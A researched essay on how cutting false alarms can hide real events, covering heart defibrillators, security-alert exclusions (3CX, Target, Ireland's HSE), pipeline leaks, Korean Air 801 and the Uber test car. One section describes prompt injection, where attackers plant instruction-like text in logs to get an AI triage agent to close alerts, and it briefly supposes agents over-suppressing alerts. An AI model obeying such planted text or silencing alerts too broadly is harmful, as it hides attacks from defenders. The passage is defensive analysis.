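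The review gives an example of how much the choice of recordings can matter. In one study of a Medtronic discriminator, sensitivity was 98.6% across 2,235 episodes. In another, which also used signals from the upper chambers to establish which episodes were truly VT, it was 90%. The studies differed in more than one way, so survivor bias may not explain the gap. Still, a doctor who had read only the first study would expect the algorithm to miss about one VT episode in 70, rather than the one in ten found in the second.

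Bedside monitors have a milder version of the same problem, because someone on the ward will usually find out that a patient is deteriorating. But if evaluators look only at the alarms that sounded, or at the average oxygen level of all patients, they may not notice a single patient whose deterioration the new limits missed.

### How often it happens

To estimate how common their cases were, Thøgersen and colleagues used data from the two institutions, out of four, that tracked all deaths among their ICD patients. These institutions recorded 47 deaths during the study period, nine of them sudden. In five of the nine, the device had failed to detect VF despite recommended settings. Those five made up 11% of all deaths and 56% of sudden deaths.

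These percentages are shares of deaths, not the risk to a patient with the same settings. Calculating that risk would require knowing how many patients had those settings and for how long. The series also had no comparison group with lower thresholds, so it can't show how many deaths the higher thresholds caused or prevented overall. With only five deaths, one or two more or fewer would change the percentages a lot. Thøgersen and colleagues say the series is too small for firm conclusions, and they don't recommend abandoning the expert advice.

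Studies that read devices after death have a different weakness, which is that people often read a device because they suspect it failed, and this can inflate the share of failures. A fatal rhythm near the time of death can also be part of dying from something else. The Barts staff found that 6 of the 21 ICDs (29%) they had downloaded after death had given no shock during VT or VF. In an Australian series that the review cites, device faults accounted for the deaths of 13 of 56 ICD patients (23%), though some of those faults were broken wires unrelated to settings.

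An American post-mortem study of sudden deaths, reported by Medical Xpress (2015), separates the causes more clearly. It included eight people with defibrillators. Five of the devices had failed to sense VF properly, while only one had missed VT because of its programming. This suggests poor sensing may be a bigger problem than high thresholds. But Thøgersen's cases show why the two are hard to separate, since a few missed signals may matter only when the threshold is already high.

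Large studies of patients with restrictive settings are much more reassuring. Thøgersen and colleagues note that the main trials and observational studies reported no deaths from untreated VT or VF among 6,414 patients. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,100 over the length of those studies. This assumes that the investigators would have recognised any such death.

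In *The impact of generic ICD programming on clinical outcomes*, Khan, Jahagirdar and colleagues (2021) tested the concern by looking back at 1,003 patients at King's College Hospital in London, which had applied one set of restrictive settings to every make of device since 2013. Among primary prevention patients whose settings followed the protocol, 91.5% received no treatment from the device, compared with 73.6% of those from before the change. Neither fainting nor deaths rose significantly.

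This is evidence that the general advice isn't causing a large rise in deaths, but it can't rule out the problem Thøgersen described. If 5 of 47 deaths were extra deaths caused by the settings, total mortality would have risen by only about 12%, and a study of a thousand patients is unlikely to detect a change that small. Deaths from other causes could also have fallen over the same decade, hiding the increase.

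More recent data support the same conclusion. Chiu, van Dijkhuizen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Unnecessary Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapy With ENHANCED Programming*, followed patients whose devices waited for 60 fast beats out of 80 before treating, twice the long setting of 30 out of 40. They observed no deaths from arrhythmia, and 10% of patients fainted during long-term follow-up. A 14-year study of young patients, *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, reports that inappropriate shocks fell rapidly after doctors raised thresholds and lengthened delays in 2013 and 2014, with no loss of sensitivity to life-threatening rhythms. The sensitivity finding depends on how well the study could identify life-threatening rhythms that the devices missed.

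Reports to the FDA of untreated arrhythmias in normally working devices rose faster than the number of implants between 2019 and 2023. The Barts review raises the possibility that higher thresholds and longer delays are responsible, but doctors may also have become more likely to look for such cases and report them. Like the Joint Commission's 98 events, these reports have no reliable denominator.

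### More lives saved, and some lost

The benefit in MADIT-RIT appears larger than the harm in the case reports, even if most cases of harm were missed. The trial implied about 19 fewer deaths per 500 patients with the high-rate setting. Barts found six deaths in a clinic of more than 4,000 patients, or less than one per 500. If the clinic found only one in ten of the real cases, the rate would still be below eight per 500. The comparison is rough because the patients and follow-up periods differ and the trial's estimate is uncertain. The 19 is also a net figure, so it already accounts for anyone in the trial who died because the device didn't treat a slower rhythm.

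Many clinics still have not adopted the restrictive settings. In *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, Saleh, Arnold and colleagues (2025) checked 1,815 primary prevention devices in a European remote-monitoring database, implanted between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 68.7% didn't meet the restrictive standard, and about a third allowed treatment at 180 beats per minute or below. In *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery*, Santobuono (2026) found that use of high-rate settings in a national cohort had reached only 15% by 2023. Patients with those settings received fewer shocks and less pacing.

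These studies define good settings differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Both suggest that many patients are still exposed to false alarms that a randomised trial linked to extra deaths, so leaving an old threshold unchanged can also be deadly. Santobuono also found that clinics rarely reprogrammed a device after implantation, so a poor initial setting tends to last.

Clinics retune implanted heart monitors, which only record, far more readily than defibrillators. *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming* covers 697 implanted monitors at 23 European centres. Doctors changed the settings on 38% of them within a year, and the vast majority of changes made the monitors less sensitive.

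The case for a higher ICD threshold rests on patients no doctor can identify, because the lives it saved appear only as a difference between two groups in a trial. Patients who died because of the higher threshold are easier to identify, provided that someone reads the device. For at least two of the men in Thøgersen's series, the stored recordings show that a lower threshold would have brought a shock in time. The Barts review recommends reading every ICD after death, preferably within 24 to 48 hours, so that a clinic can keep a setting that saves lives on average and still identify the patients who died because of it.

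## Security alerts: exclusions, automatic closing and AI triage

Retuning alarms carries an extra risk in a security operations centre (SOC) because intruders, unlike hospital patients, try to avoid detection, usually by looking like ordinary users or trusted programs. Once the team stops looking at some kind of activity, an attacker can hide in it.

Even so, the pressure to retune is strong. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that because intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance. If one event in 100,000 belongs to an intrusion, a detector that flags one in 1,000 harmless events produces about 100 false alarms for each true one, even if it misses nothing.

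### From detection rule to closed alert

Suppose a company's accounting program updates itself, and the new version loads code into memory in an unusual way. Each of the company's computers runs an endpoint detection tool, which watches programs for suspicious behaviour. One of the tool's rules flags this technique because malicious software often uses it. The tool therefore raises an alert (the usual word for an alarm in security), gives it a severity score, and may also quarantine the program.

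The alert goes to a central system that collects logs and alerts from the whole network, combines related ones and puts them in a queue. An analyst then *triages* the alert, which means deciding whether to close it or pass it on for investigation. The analyst might check who made the program, what else it did, and whether the same thing appears on other computers.

Much of this depends on knowing what is normal on that network. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) quotes an analyst whose team puzzled over a huge amount of unfamiliar traffic. Somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them, and even the networking staff at the next desks knew nothing about it.

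In the accounting example, the analyst finds that the program's maker changed how it starts, and closes the alert as a false positive. But the program will start the same way tomorrow on every computer. To stop the alert from coming back, the analyst can write an *exclusion*, an instruction for the tool to ignore matching activity.

### What analysts mean by "false positive"

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs (five in Britain, one in Bulgaria and one in India). In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives. The 99% in the paper's title comes from one lead analyst's description of the alarms at work, not a count. Another practitioner said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and a third said that 50 in 200 were legitimate.

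The interviews showed that "false positive" covers two different things. Sometimes the rule is wrong about what happened. One SOC had a customer that sold a "drop table", probably a folding side table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off, because real attacks use the same words.

More often, according to one interviewee, the rule correctly detects activity that has a legitimate business reason. Analysts called this a *benign trigger*. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will find many of them, because many companies still run old versions, but the customer already knows and has decided to accept it.

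The furniture shop alarm needs a better rule, but the outdated Java is a real weakness that an attacker could use, and hiding its alarm doesn't fix it. If analysts close both alerts as "false positive", it will be hard for anyone reading them later, or any tuner learning from them, to tell the two apart.

Practitioners were much less sure about missed events. Five of the 20 agreed that their tools often miss real events, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Uncertainty is what one would expect, since practitioners see every false alarm but almost none of the missed events.

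The sample was small and not random, since managers passed the survey on to their own staff. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), an earlier interview study, found that analysts didn't consider false positives a significant problem. The findings may differ partly because the term "false positive" is vague. An analyst who considers the Java alarm correct could be overwhelmed by alarms and still report few false ones.

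### Why exclusions outlast their reasons

An exclusion can be narrow or wide. SmarterTools' *Adding an Exclusion for SmarterMail's Installer When Using SentinelOne* shows customers how to use an alert to exclude a mail program's installer. The exclusion identifies files by their *hashes*, short codes computed from a file's contents, so it stops matching if the file changes. NinjaOne's *SentinelOne Troubleshooting* recommends excluding the company's signing certificate, which covers every program NinjaOne signs. NinjaOne's software includes tools for patching and remotely controlling computers, which would also be very useful to an intruder.

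Products differ in the details, but the choices work roughly like this:

| What the exclusion covers | After the program's next update | If attackers tamper with that update |
|---|---|---|
| One exact file | Alerts come back | The tool can still raise an alert |
| Everything the maker signs | No alerts | No alert if the signature is valid |
| Everything in the program's folder | No alerts | No alert |
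| One rule, for one program | That rule stays silent | Other rules can still raise an alert |

Narrow exclusions are safer, but someone has to deal with the same alert again after every update. A busy team will therefore be tempted to exclude the whole certificate or folder.

Once the exclusion is there, nobody has much reason to look at it again, because it produces no alerts if it works. It stays even if the person who knew why it was necessary leaves or the company replaces the program. Removing it could bring back unwanted alerts or block something the business needs, while the benefit is visible only if an attack happens.

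An intruder can exploit these exclusions, because malware in an excluded folder, or malware with a stolen but valid signature, is treated like the program the analyst meant to exclude. The intruder may not even need to know that the exclusion exists, because customers are most likely to have excluded popular business programs.

### 3CX: customers excluded a program that was under attack

3CX makes phone software and claims more than 600,000 business customers. In March 2023 it distributed versions of its desktop app that contained malicious code, hidden there by attackers whom security companies linked to North Korea. The app carried 3CX's genuine signature, and Huntress (2023), a security company, found malicious copies signed on 13 March. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that the infected Mac version was also notarised, meaning it had passed Apple's automated checks.

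SentinelOne (2023) reported a spike in alerts about the 3CX desktop app from 22 March, and its tool quarantined the infected installers by default. Some customers asked about the alerts on 3CX's forum. According to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*, the moderators appeared to treat the alerts as SentinelOne's mistake and told customers to contact SentinelOne.

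3CX checked the update by submitting it to VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with scores of antivirus engines, and got no new warnings. According to ReversingLabs, 3CX's chief executive said the company therefore assumed the alert was a false positive. The security company CrowdStrike reported the attack publicly on 29 March, and 3CX then told customers to uninstall the app. 3CX's own account of the incident starts with a report it received that day, a week after its customers' first alerts.

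In the meantime, some customers had written exclusions for the app, though it isn't clear how many. Fortinet says "many organizations" did, and ReversingLabs adds that companies managing security for others did too. Huntress' *Contextualizing Events & Enabling Defense* also describes organisations that excluded the app, but warns that the evidence was incomplete. All three companies sell security products, and none gives a count. Huntress did send 2,783 incident reports about malicious copies of the app, out of about 8,000 computers running 3CX software, but that is the number of infected computers it found, not of exclusions.

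The customers had good reason to want the app back, since blocking it did them the same damage whether the alarm was true or false. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) quotes a support ticket that began "You demolished my call center." The company's tool had blocked the app, and the customer had been unable to make or receive calls for a day. Even after the attack was public, Huntress chose not to cut off infected computers automatically, because that might have taken phone systems offline.

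Huntress points out that customers could have switched to the browser version of the app while someone investigated. This safer option would have kept the phones working and the alerts on, though it would have been somewhat less convenient.

According to Elastic, the malicious code waited seven days after installation before fetching more files and contacting the attackers' servers. Anyone who investigated the first alert would therefore have found little else wrong, and an exclusion written that day would already have been in place when the next stage began.

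Fortinet installed the infected app on a test machine, and its tool raised one alert because of how the app opens a network port. The clean version triggers the same alert, so Fortinet considers it safe to exclude that rule for this app. When the later stage ran, a different rule, which rarely gives false alarms, detected and blocked it. An analyst who had excluded the whole app instead of only the first rule would have lost this second rule too.

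So 3CX is a case of retuning. People saw the first alerts but misjudged them, and exclusions then filtered out later ones. How much harm the exclusions did is unknown. CrowdStrike saw attackers actively working inside victims' networks in only a few cases, and MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) records that the attackers concentrated on defence and cryptocurrency firms. Palo Alto Networks claims that customers who overrode its block "learned painful lessons", but does not describe those lessons.

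A false alarm in the same week shows why the customers' guess was plausible. Ullrich, of the SANS Technology Institute, notes that Microsoft Defender wrongly marked many links to Zoom, the video-call service, as malicious and flooded security teams with alerts. An analyst who assumed that every alert about well-known communications software was a mistake would have dismissed the real 3CX warnings along with the false Zoom ones.

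### Target: staff didn't act on the alerts

In late 2013, attackers stole details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. The main public reconstruction is *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation.

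The attackers first got into Target's network on 12 November, using a refrigeration contractor's login details. On 30 November they installed software to move the stolen card data out, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. Target's new FireEye detection system reportedly raised an urgent alert each time. Target's ordinary antivirus software had also flagged one of the same servers around 28 November. Data began leaving on 2 December. An article quoted in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) therefore argues that a prompt response could have prevented the theft. Target told Congress that it didn't know of the breach until the Department of Justice called on 12 December.

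Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's SOC in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to the Minneapolis SOC, which took no action. As far as the public record shows, nobody had raised a threshold or written an exclusion for this malware, so this was a failure of response rather than of retuning.

False alarms may still have contributed. FireEye's alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee's staff thought the team might have taken it for a false positive if the system often raised alarms. That remains a guess, because the staff didn't report how many alerts the team was receiving.

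Target had also turned off a feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. This isn't retuning either, since it didn't change which events raised an alert, but it left the response entirely to the people reading the alerts. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most SOCs avoid automatic action because false alarms have made them distrust their tools and because they fear disrupting the business. The 3CX customer's silent call centre is an example of such disruption. False alarms can therefore let a real attack through even when they don't lead anyone to change an alert.

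### Ireland's health service: nobody followed the alerts up

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services and had about 70,000 computers and other devices in 2021. Early on 14 May that year, attackers encrypted its systems and demanded a ransom. Staff across the country went back to pen and paper. The attackers released a decryption key six days later, but recovery took more than four months.

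PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the independent review that the HSE commissioned, found several detections in the eight weeks before the attack, none of which led the HSE to open an investigation:

- On 18 March, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. On 31 March, antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware groups often use on that employee's computer, according to BornCity's *Insides on Ireland's health service executive ransomware case in May 2021*.
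- On 7 May, the antivirus software found one of these tools on six servers. HHS, the US health department, notes in its summary that the HSE didn't act properly on those alerts either.
- On 12 May, a hospital told the HSE's central IT office about malicious activity. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) identifies it as Beaumont Hospital in Dublin.
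- On 13 May, the HSE's antivirus provider emailed its security team about "unhandled threat events". The attack began at about one o'clock the next morning.

Two organisations linked to the same network, Beaumont and the Department of Health, acted on their alerts and stopped the ransomware on their own systems. The Irish Times reports that a security company passed on a warning of suspicious activity to the department, which called in the national cyber security centre and blocked most of the attack. The detections were good enough to act on when someone had the time and skill.

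The HSE mostly lacked such people. The Stack reports that the HSE had no effective way to monitor and investigate alerts across its network, and that its few security managers were busy checking the COVID-19 vaccination systems. The early alerts may have reached nobody able to understand them, which would make the intrusion a missed event at that stage. By 12 and 13 May, people at the HSE had received explicit warnings and failed to follow them up. Neither failure came from retuning. Cutting false alarms would probably not have helped much, because the HSE needed people to respond to the true ones.

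### AI agents that triage alerts

An AI triage agent does the analyst's first job, which is to read the alert, search the logs and other sources for context, and give a verdict with reasons. Depending on how the team sets it up, the agent can recommend an action or close the alerts it classifies as harmless without a person reading them.

Automatic closing is a form of suppression, because the detector raises an alarm but nobody who could act on it sees it. It is still easier to check than an exclusion, which may leave no alert at all. A closed alert stays in the records with the agent's reasons, so a person can reopen it.

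An agent might well have helped the HSE, because it wouldn't have been distracted by work on the vaccination system, and ransomware tools on six servers are an obvious clue. But it would still have needed a person to escalate to, or permission to disconnect the servers itself. At Target, the analysts in Bangalore had already done what a triage agent would do, and the people they alerted didn't act on the warning.

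3CX would have been a harder test. Between 22 and 28 March, an agent looking for context would have found a valid signature from a well-known company, a clean result from VirusTotal, and forum moderators blaming the detection tool. All of this pointed to a false positive, and an agent that relied on this evidence would have made the same mistake as the human analysts, perhaps at hundreds of companies within an hour. To do better, it would have had to examine what the program was doing. Palo Alto Networks' researchers needed almost a day to work out what their own AI-based detector had found.

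That company presents 3CX as a success for AI because its detector blocked the attack days before anyone announced it. The block was valuable, but this is a vendor's account of one attack, and it omits how many harmless programs the detector blocked that month and how many attacks it missed.

The same problem affects the figures a SOC would naturally use to judge a triage agent. It can easily read time saved and false positives removed off the ticket system, but not missed attacks. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real attacks, and its verdicts match those of expert analysts 98% of the time. The 200 disagreements could all be harmless alerts that it passed on unnecessarily, or they could include all 100 attacks. An agent that closed all 10,000 alerts without reading them would match the experts on 99% of alerts, while saving the most time and removing the most false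 positives.

A useful evaluation therefore has to report sensitivity separately, by showing how many of the alerts known to come from real attacks the agent closed. It should also compare the agent with people, who make mistakes too. For both, one wrongly closed attack can do far more harm than many unnecessary escalations, so a single overall accuracy score isn't enough.

The labels used to evaluate agents also need checking. In *False positive EDR System Alert*, a thread on 3CX's forum, staff marked an alert as a false positive because they had received no updates and nobody else had reported anything similar. They may have been right, but a lack of reports doesn't show that an alert is false. An evaluation that treated such labels as the truth would penalise an agent for investigating further.

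Alahmadi and colleagues found that 18 of their 20 survey participants considered a human essential for detecting and initially analysing possible attacks. This is weak evidence about today's AI agents, because only two of the 20 reported using any tool based on machine learning, and the survey predates such agents.

### When the attacker writes part of the evidence

Attackers write some of the text in security logs, including the names of their files, the usernames they try, the web addresses they request and the subject lines of their emails. They have long used this text to mislead people. At Target, the attackers disguised the software that moved the card data as a product of BMC Software, a legitimate company. In the 3CX attack, several of the attackers' servers had names that resembled Microsoft or Akamai services.

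Using a language model to triage alerts adds a risk that fixed thresholds, despite their many weaknesses, don't have. The model receives both its instructions and the log entries as text, and it doesn't always keep the two apart. An attacker can therefore try to get an alert closed by putting text in a log field that looks like an instruction to the agent, or like a colleague's note saying the activity is authorised. This attack, called *prompt injection*, doesn't always work, and developers can make it harder by marking log text as untrusted and training models to disregard instructions in it.

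One sensible precaution is to let such text be a reason to escalate an alert but never a reason to close it. An odd filename could then lead to escalation, but closing the alert would require evidence from somewhere the attacker couldn't write, such as the company's own record of planned changes. An attacker could still plant suspicious text to cause false alarms. Evidence out of an attacker's reach can also be hard to find, since in the 3CX attack even the signature on the malicious file was genuine.

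The damage from fooling the agent also depends on what it has permission to do. If it can only close alerts, the attacker has to fool it again each time the malware sets one off, but if it can also write exclusions, fooling it once may be enough to prevent later alerts.

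## Industrial plants, pipelines and transport

On 24 July 1994, part of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales exploded. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant that morning, and operators had spent about five hours trying to keep one unit running. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, they faced 275 alarms, according to the investigation by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The alarms came every 2.4 seconds on average, too fast for anyone to read, understand and act on each one.

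According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a valve at the outlet of a vessel was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel. When it was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off waste gas. The flare system couldn't handle that much liquid, a pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited.

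Most of the 275 alarms may well have been true, since dozens of pressures and levels really are outside their limits in a plant that badly upset. But alarms about the consequences of a fault don't help much in finding its cause, and the regulator lists the excessive number of alarms as one reason the operators responded less effectively. It also blames poor maintenance, a plant modification whose risks nobody had assessed, and control screens that gave no overview of the process. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had a better chance of noticing that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it.

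So keeping every alarm isn't necessarily the cautious choice. Industry has since written standards for managing alarms, which a later section covers. The harder problem is that people cutting alarms can remove the wrong ones.

### How pipeline operators look for leaks

The comparison that would have helped at Milford Haven, flow in against flow out, is also a standard way to find leaks in a pipeline. If more oil enters than leaves, some of it may be escaping. But a pipeline also stores oil, and the amount it stores changes:

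imbalance = volume in − volume out − increase in the volume stored

When pumps raise the pressure in a pipeline, the oil compresses slightly and the steel stretches, so the same pipe holds more. In steady running the stored volume barely changes, and comparing inflow with outflow is quite accurate. During a start-up, more oil goes in than comes out for a while, just as it would with a leak. The software has to estimate how much of the difference is storage, using pressure and temperature readings from a limited number of points, and its estimate is worst when the pressures are changing.

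If an operator kept the steady-running threshold during start-ups, many of them would set off a false alarm, so the operator might loosen the threshold until the line settles down. Suppose a pipeline carries 500,000 gallons an hour, and its leak alarm sounds when measured inflow and outflow differ by 1% in steady running or 10% during start-up. In steady running, a leak of 4,000 gallons an hour would not trigger the alarm and could release 96,000 gallons in a day. During start-up, even a leak of 40,000 gallons an hour would not trigger it. These percentages are invented, and real limits depend on the meters, the length of the line and the software, but loosening any such threshold lets larger leaks go undetected. Start-ups and shutdowns also put extra stress on the pipe, so the detector is least sensitive at a time when a rupture is more likely.

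Operators can recover some sensitivity by measuring over longer periods, because the oil lost from a leak adds up while random meter errors partly cancel out. Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, therefore had leak alarms for periods of five minutes, 20 minutes and two hours. The five-minute alarm signalled the largest leaks, and the two-hour alarm could detect smaller ones, but only after more oil had escaped.

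### Seventeen hours at Marshall, Michigan

Enbridge's system detected the rupture of its Line 6B within minutes, but the people reading the alarms explained them away for more than 17 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

On 25 July 2010, controllers in Edmonton, Alberta, were shutting down the pipeline for a planned ten-hour stop. At 5:58 p.m. the pipe split open near Marshall, Michigan, along a crack more than six feet long. Three alarms for pressure and a pump station shutdown appeared almost at once. By 6:03 p.m. the controller had also received a five-minute leak alarm, the most serious kind.

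An analyst who specialised in the leak software told the controller that the cause was *column separation*, a bubble of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipe drops too low, leaving a gap between two stretches of oil. It distorts the flow comparison because oil pumped in fills the gap instead of coming out at the far end. A few minutes later the leak alarm cleared by itself because the line had stopped. With almost no oil flowing in or out, the software had no imbalance to detect, however much oil was draining through the hole. The controllers stopped worrying once the alarm cleared.

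The next shift, whose lead had not heard about the earlier leak alarm, restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. New leak alarms began eight minutes later. The controller was soon pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour towards Marshall, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons in roughly an hour. The controller told the terminal that the line must have drained out during the stop, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." Staff shut the line down at about 5:03 a.m.

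At 6:35 a.m. the shift lead and a supervisor discussed the alarm with the analyst on duty, who called it "false" because column separation makes the software unreliable. The supervisor suggested trying again. They pumped for another half hour from 7:20 a.m., got more alarms and almost no pressure, and stopped. A manager had agreed to a third attempt when a gas company employee in Marshall phoned at 11:17 a.m. to report oil in a creek. Enbridge began closing valves within a minute.

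About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, and Enbridge had pumped 81% of that into the line during the two restarts. If the controllers had left the line shut after the first alarm, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons. By the time of the NTSB's report, the clean-up had cost more than $767 million, and about 320 people had reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

### Why column separation seemed convincing

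The analysts had often seen column separation. One said it accounted for three of every five calls in a typical 12-hour shift, while few of the controllers had ever seen a rupture. The NTSB thinks this experience affected their ability to read the alarms correctly. This was an unusual kind of alarm fatigue, in which staff answered every alarm and discussed several at length but always attributed them to column separation.

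But that experience came from the whole network. On Line 6B, Enbridge had recorded only three leak alarms caused by column separation in the year before the rupture, all near a terminal further downstream. Column separation usually happens where a pipe climbs over high ground, and the land around Marshall is nearly flat. The share of leak alarms that were real across all of Enbridge's lines was therefore a poor guide to whether the alarm at Marshall was real.

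The analysts made a worse error by treating a bubble in the pipe as an alternative explanation to a leak. They may have been right that there was a bubble, but a leak could have caused it. A rupture lets oil out and leaves a void, which the software reports as column separation.

Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its controllers attributed a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and faulty instruments and pumped for more than an hour into the broken line. The company responded with a rule that controllers had to shut the line down if nobody could explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. By 2010, one controller told investigators, staff had become used to exceeding the limit. On the night of the Marshall spill, a shift lead also used an unapproved draft procedure that started the ten-minute count only after the estimated time needed to refill the pipe. An AI agent with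 access to the company's documents could just as easily follow an unapproved draft.

The lack of complaints to the company also reassured staff. When a shift lead asked about sending someone to walk the line, the regional manager answered, "We haven't had any phone calls." Residents had been calling emergency services about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but dispatchers thought it was natural gas and told later callers that the fire department had already investigated. Customers of the phone software 3CX likewise took a lack of other reports as evidence that an alert was false.

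The alarms reached people who could have stopped the pumps, so this was not a case of retuning. A higher threshold would have been useless, because most of the oil was missing. The NTSB recommended that Enbridge keep its leak detection accurate during start-ups, shutdowns and column separation, which means improving the detector. It also found that controllers hadn't checked the line's elevation, recent pressures or alarm history before accepting the analysts' conclusion. An AI agent could check all three within seconds of an alarm, which seems a much better first job for it than deciding which leak alarms to silence.

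A more recent spill suggests the industry hasn't solved the problem. On 15 November 2023, an underwater pipeline owned by Third Coast, a Houston company, released about 1.1 million gallons of crude oil off Louisiana, according to the NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*. The controller noticed pressure changes at about 6:45 p.m., the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025). Newsday reports that the company didn't shut the line down until nearly 13 hours after its data first showed signs of a problem. The NTSB blamed underwater landslides for the leak but concluded that a faster response could have made the spill much smaller.

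### Korean Air 801: a warning system with its warnings off

The system at Marshall raised alarms that people rejected, whereas on Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, someone had suppressed the alarm in advance.

Air traffic controllers there had a *minimum safe altitude warning* system, which compares each aircraft's reported altitude with the lowest safe altitude at its location. If the aircraft is too low, the system alerts the controller, who can warn the crew by radio. Hills near an airport can set it off during a normal descent, so nuisance alerts are a problem.

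Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, was approaching Guam on 6 August 1997. The airport's glideslope, the radio beam that shows pilots the correct angle of descent, was out of service, so the crew had to come down in steps, checking their altitude at each one. They descended too early, and at 1:42:26 a.m. the aircraft hit high ground about three miles short of the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to the NTSB's *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801, Boeing 747-300, HL7468* (2000).

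Investigators who visited the radar facility found that the system could generate low-altitude alerts in almost none of Guam's airspace. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes this as an intentional change, "neither a fluke nor a malfunction". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the system, had made the change to eliminate nuisance alerts. The FAA's own account, *Boeing 747-300*, refers to "reliability concerns".

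The system covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles, and the FAA had inhibited alerts within 54 miles of the centre. Alerts remained active only in a one-mile-wide ring over the ocean, less than 4% of the area. A team that judged the change by the number of nuisance alerts would have called it a complete success. An AI agent told to reduce nuisance alerts and allowed to draw exclusion zones could easily do the same.

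The timing suggests that the lost warning might have mattered a great deal:

| Time before impact | What happened, or would have happened |
|---|---|
| About 64 seconds | With its original settings, the ground system would have alerted the radar controller |
| Last few seconds | The first officer called for the crew to abandon the landing |
| 0 (1:42:26 a.m.) | The aircraft hit Nimitz Hill |

The radar controller had handed the flight over to the airport tower, so a warning would have had to go from one controller to the other and then to the crew. The NTSB judged that 64 seconds was enough time to relay the warning and for the pilots to climb. But the aircraft's own equipment was calling out its height as it descended, and the captain didn't react in time. A controller's urgent message is harder to overlook than a routine callout, but no one can be sure the captain would have acted on it.

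This is why the NTSB treated the inhibited system as a contributing factor. It found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to check it. In its recommendations after the investigation, the board also faulted the FAA for not managing the system adequately.

The FAA had a legitimate reason to want fewer alerts, since controllers who hear a warning for every normal landing may stop passing warnings on. But its remedy was far too broad. It could have identified which approaches set off the nuisance alerts and adjusted the limits there, leaving the rest of the island protected.

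### The Uber test car: one second of delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. A driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The software often misclassified harmless things as hazards, and needless emergency stops are dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. Uber's engineers had therefore added a feature called *action suppression*. When the software detected an emergency, it held back any planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took control.

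NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, but didn't predict that she would cross the car's path |
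| 1.5 | It changed its mind again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised a bicycle in its path, and action suppression began |
| 0.2 | Action suppression ended; the car began to slow gently and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The driver took the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the driver braked after the impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the car as alerting the driver while it suppressed the braking, but in the NTSB's timeline the alert came only when the one-second delay ended. The delay therefore held back the warning as well as the brakes, although an immediate beep would have done almost no harm if the hazard had turned out to be false.

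The evidence is too weak to conclude that the delay killed her. The driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have drawn the driver's attention perhaps a fifth of a second sooner, and people typically need a second or more to react. Removing the delay might not have produced hard braking either, because Uber's software applied full braking only if it could avoid a collision altogether. Otherwise it slowed the car gently and left the rest to the driver.

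If the car had braked hard as soon as it detected the danger, it would have reached the point of impact at about 25 miles per hour. This estimate assumes that the car started about 23 metres away, the distance it covers in 1.2 seconds at 43 miles per hour. It also assumes that the brakes take 0.3 seconds to take effect and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a reasonable figure for a dry road. Herzberg would probably still have been hit, but pedestrians survive a collision at 25 miles per hour far more often than one at 39.

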